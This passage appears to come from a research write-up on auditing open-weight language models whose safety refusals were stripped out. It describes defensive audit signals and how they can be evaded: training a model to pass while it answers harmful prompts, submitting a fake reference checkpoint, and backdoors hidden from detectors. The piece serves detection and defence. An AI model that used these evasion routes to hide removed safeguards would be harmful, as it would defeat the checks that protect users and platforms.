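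The activation gap should distinguish removed refusals from added ones, because adding refusals shouldn't shrink it. It is unknown how well the combined score does this, because the 37 harmless models included none with strengthened refusals. Hurtado accepts that the estimated false-alarm rate is probably too low for such models. This will matter more if defenders start to publish many of them.

A model can refuse less without becoming more willing to do harm, or the reverse. The activation gap measures whether the refusal mechanism is present, not whether the model represents a request as harmful. Other researchers have found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

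### Owners who train against the audit

Someone who has the weights and knows how the audit works can train a model to pass it. Hurtado showed this with one 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. After training aimed at both signals, E₁ was 0.29 and ρ was 1.82. Both values look harmless, yet the model gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. It lost little ability, with scores falling from 59% to 58% on a general knowledge test and from 57% to 51% on school mathematics. Hurtado withheld the weights.

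Ordinary uncensoring doesn't accidentally produce this effect. In six Qwen models that Hurtado fully fine-tuned, E₁ stayed high while the refusals disappeared. This is somewhat surprising, because retraining all the weights could have spread the change over many directions, but six models from one family are too few to show how general the result is.

Adding more signals makes evasion harder but still possible. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that one countermeasure hid a backdoor from methods that compare activations or outputs, while others hid it from methods that compare weights. No single detection method resisted both kinds of countermeasure. Hurtado's audit combines weights and activations, but the Qwen model evaded both at once.

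So the audit suits a site where most people who upload uncensored models advertise them openly, because it can still find the ones with missing or misleading labels. It gives much less assurance to someone who suspects that a particular supplier has deliberately tampered with a model.

### Signed checkpoints as a root of trust

The simplest way to evade the audit is to supply an inauthentic reference model. If uploaders could name any model as the original, they could name one that had already lost its refusals. The weight difference would then contain little or no refusal edit, and ρ would be close to 1, because the two models would represent harmful requests in much the same way. This takes no training or skill. Hurtado tried it with two uncensored models, and both passed.

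Hurtado proposes taking the reference from the developer, never from the uploader. The developer calculates the hash of the original checkpoint and signs it, attaching a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Before an audit, the site downloads the reference, recalculates the hash and checks the signature. A substituted reference fails this check, so the site detects the problem before comparing any weights. Hurtado also mentions hardware that certifies how a model was trained.

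The hash works for the reference, which has to be identical to the original, though it couldn't be used to judge the suspect, which doesn't. The same check makes adapters easier to audit. Lelle notes that an adapter's publisher can't alter the base model that goes with it, since anyone can check that model's hash.

A signature proves who published a reference, but not that it is the right one for a given suspect. Mistakenly using a close relative of the right reference seems tolerable, since the audit still flagged a Qwen3 model when comparing it with its base. If a suspect's history is unclear, a site could subtract each signed release with the same architecture and use the one that leaves the smallest difference. Hurtado suggests also running the refusal audit on the declared parent, which might expose an uncensored model presented as an original, but this check is so far untested.
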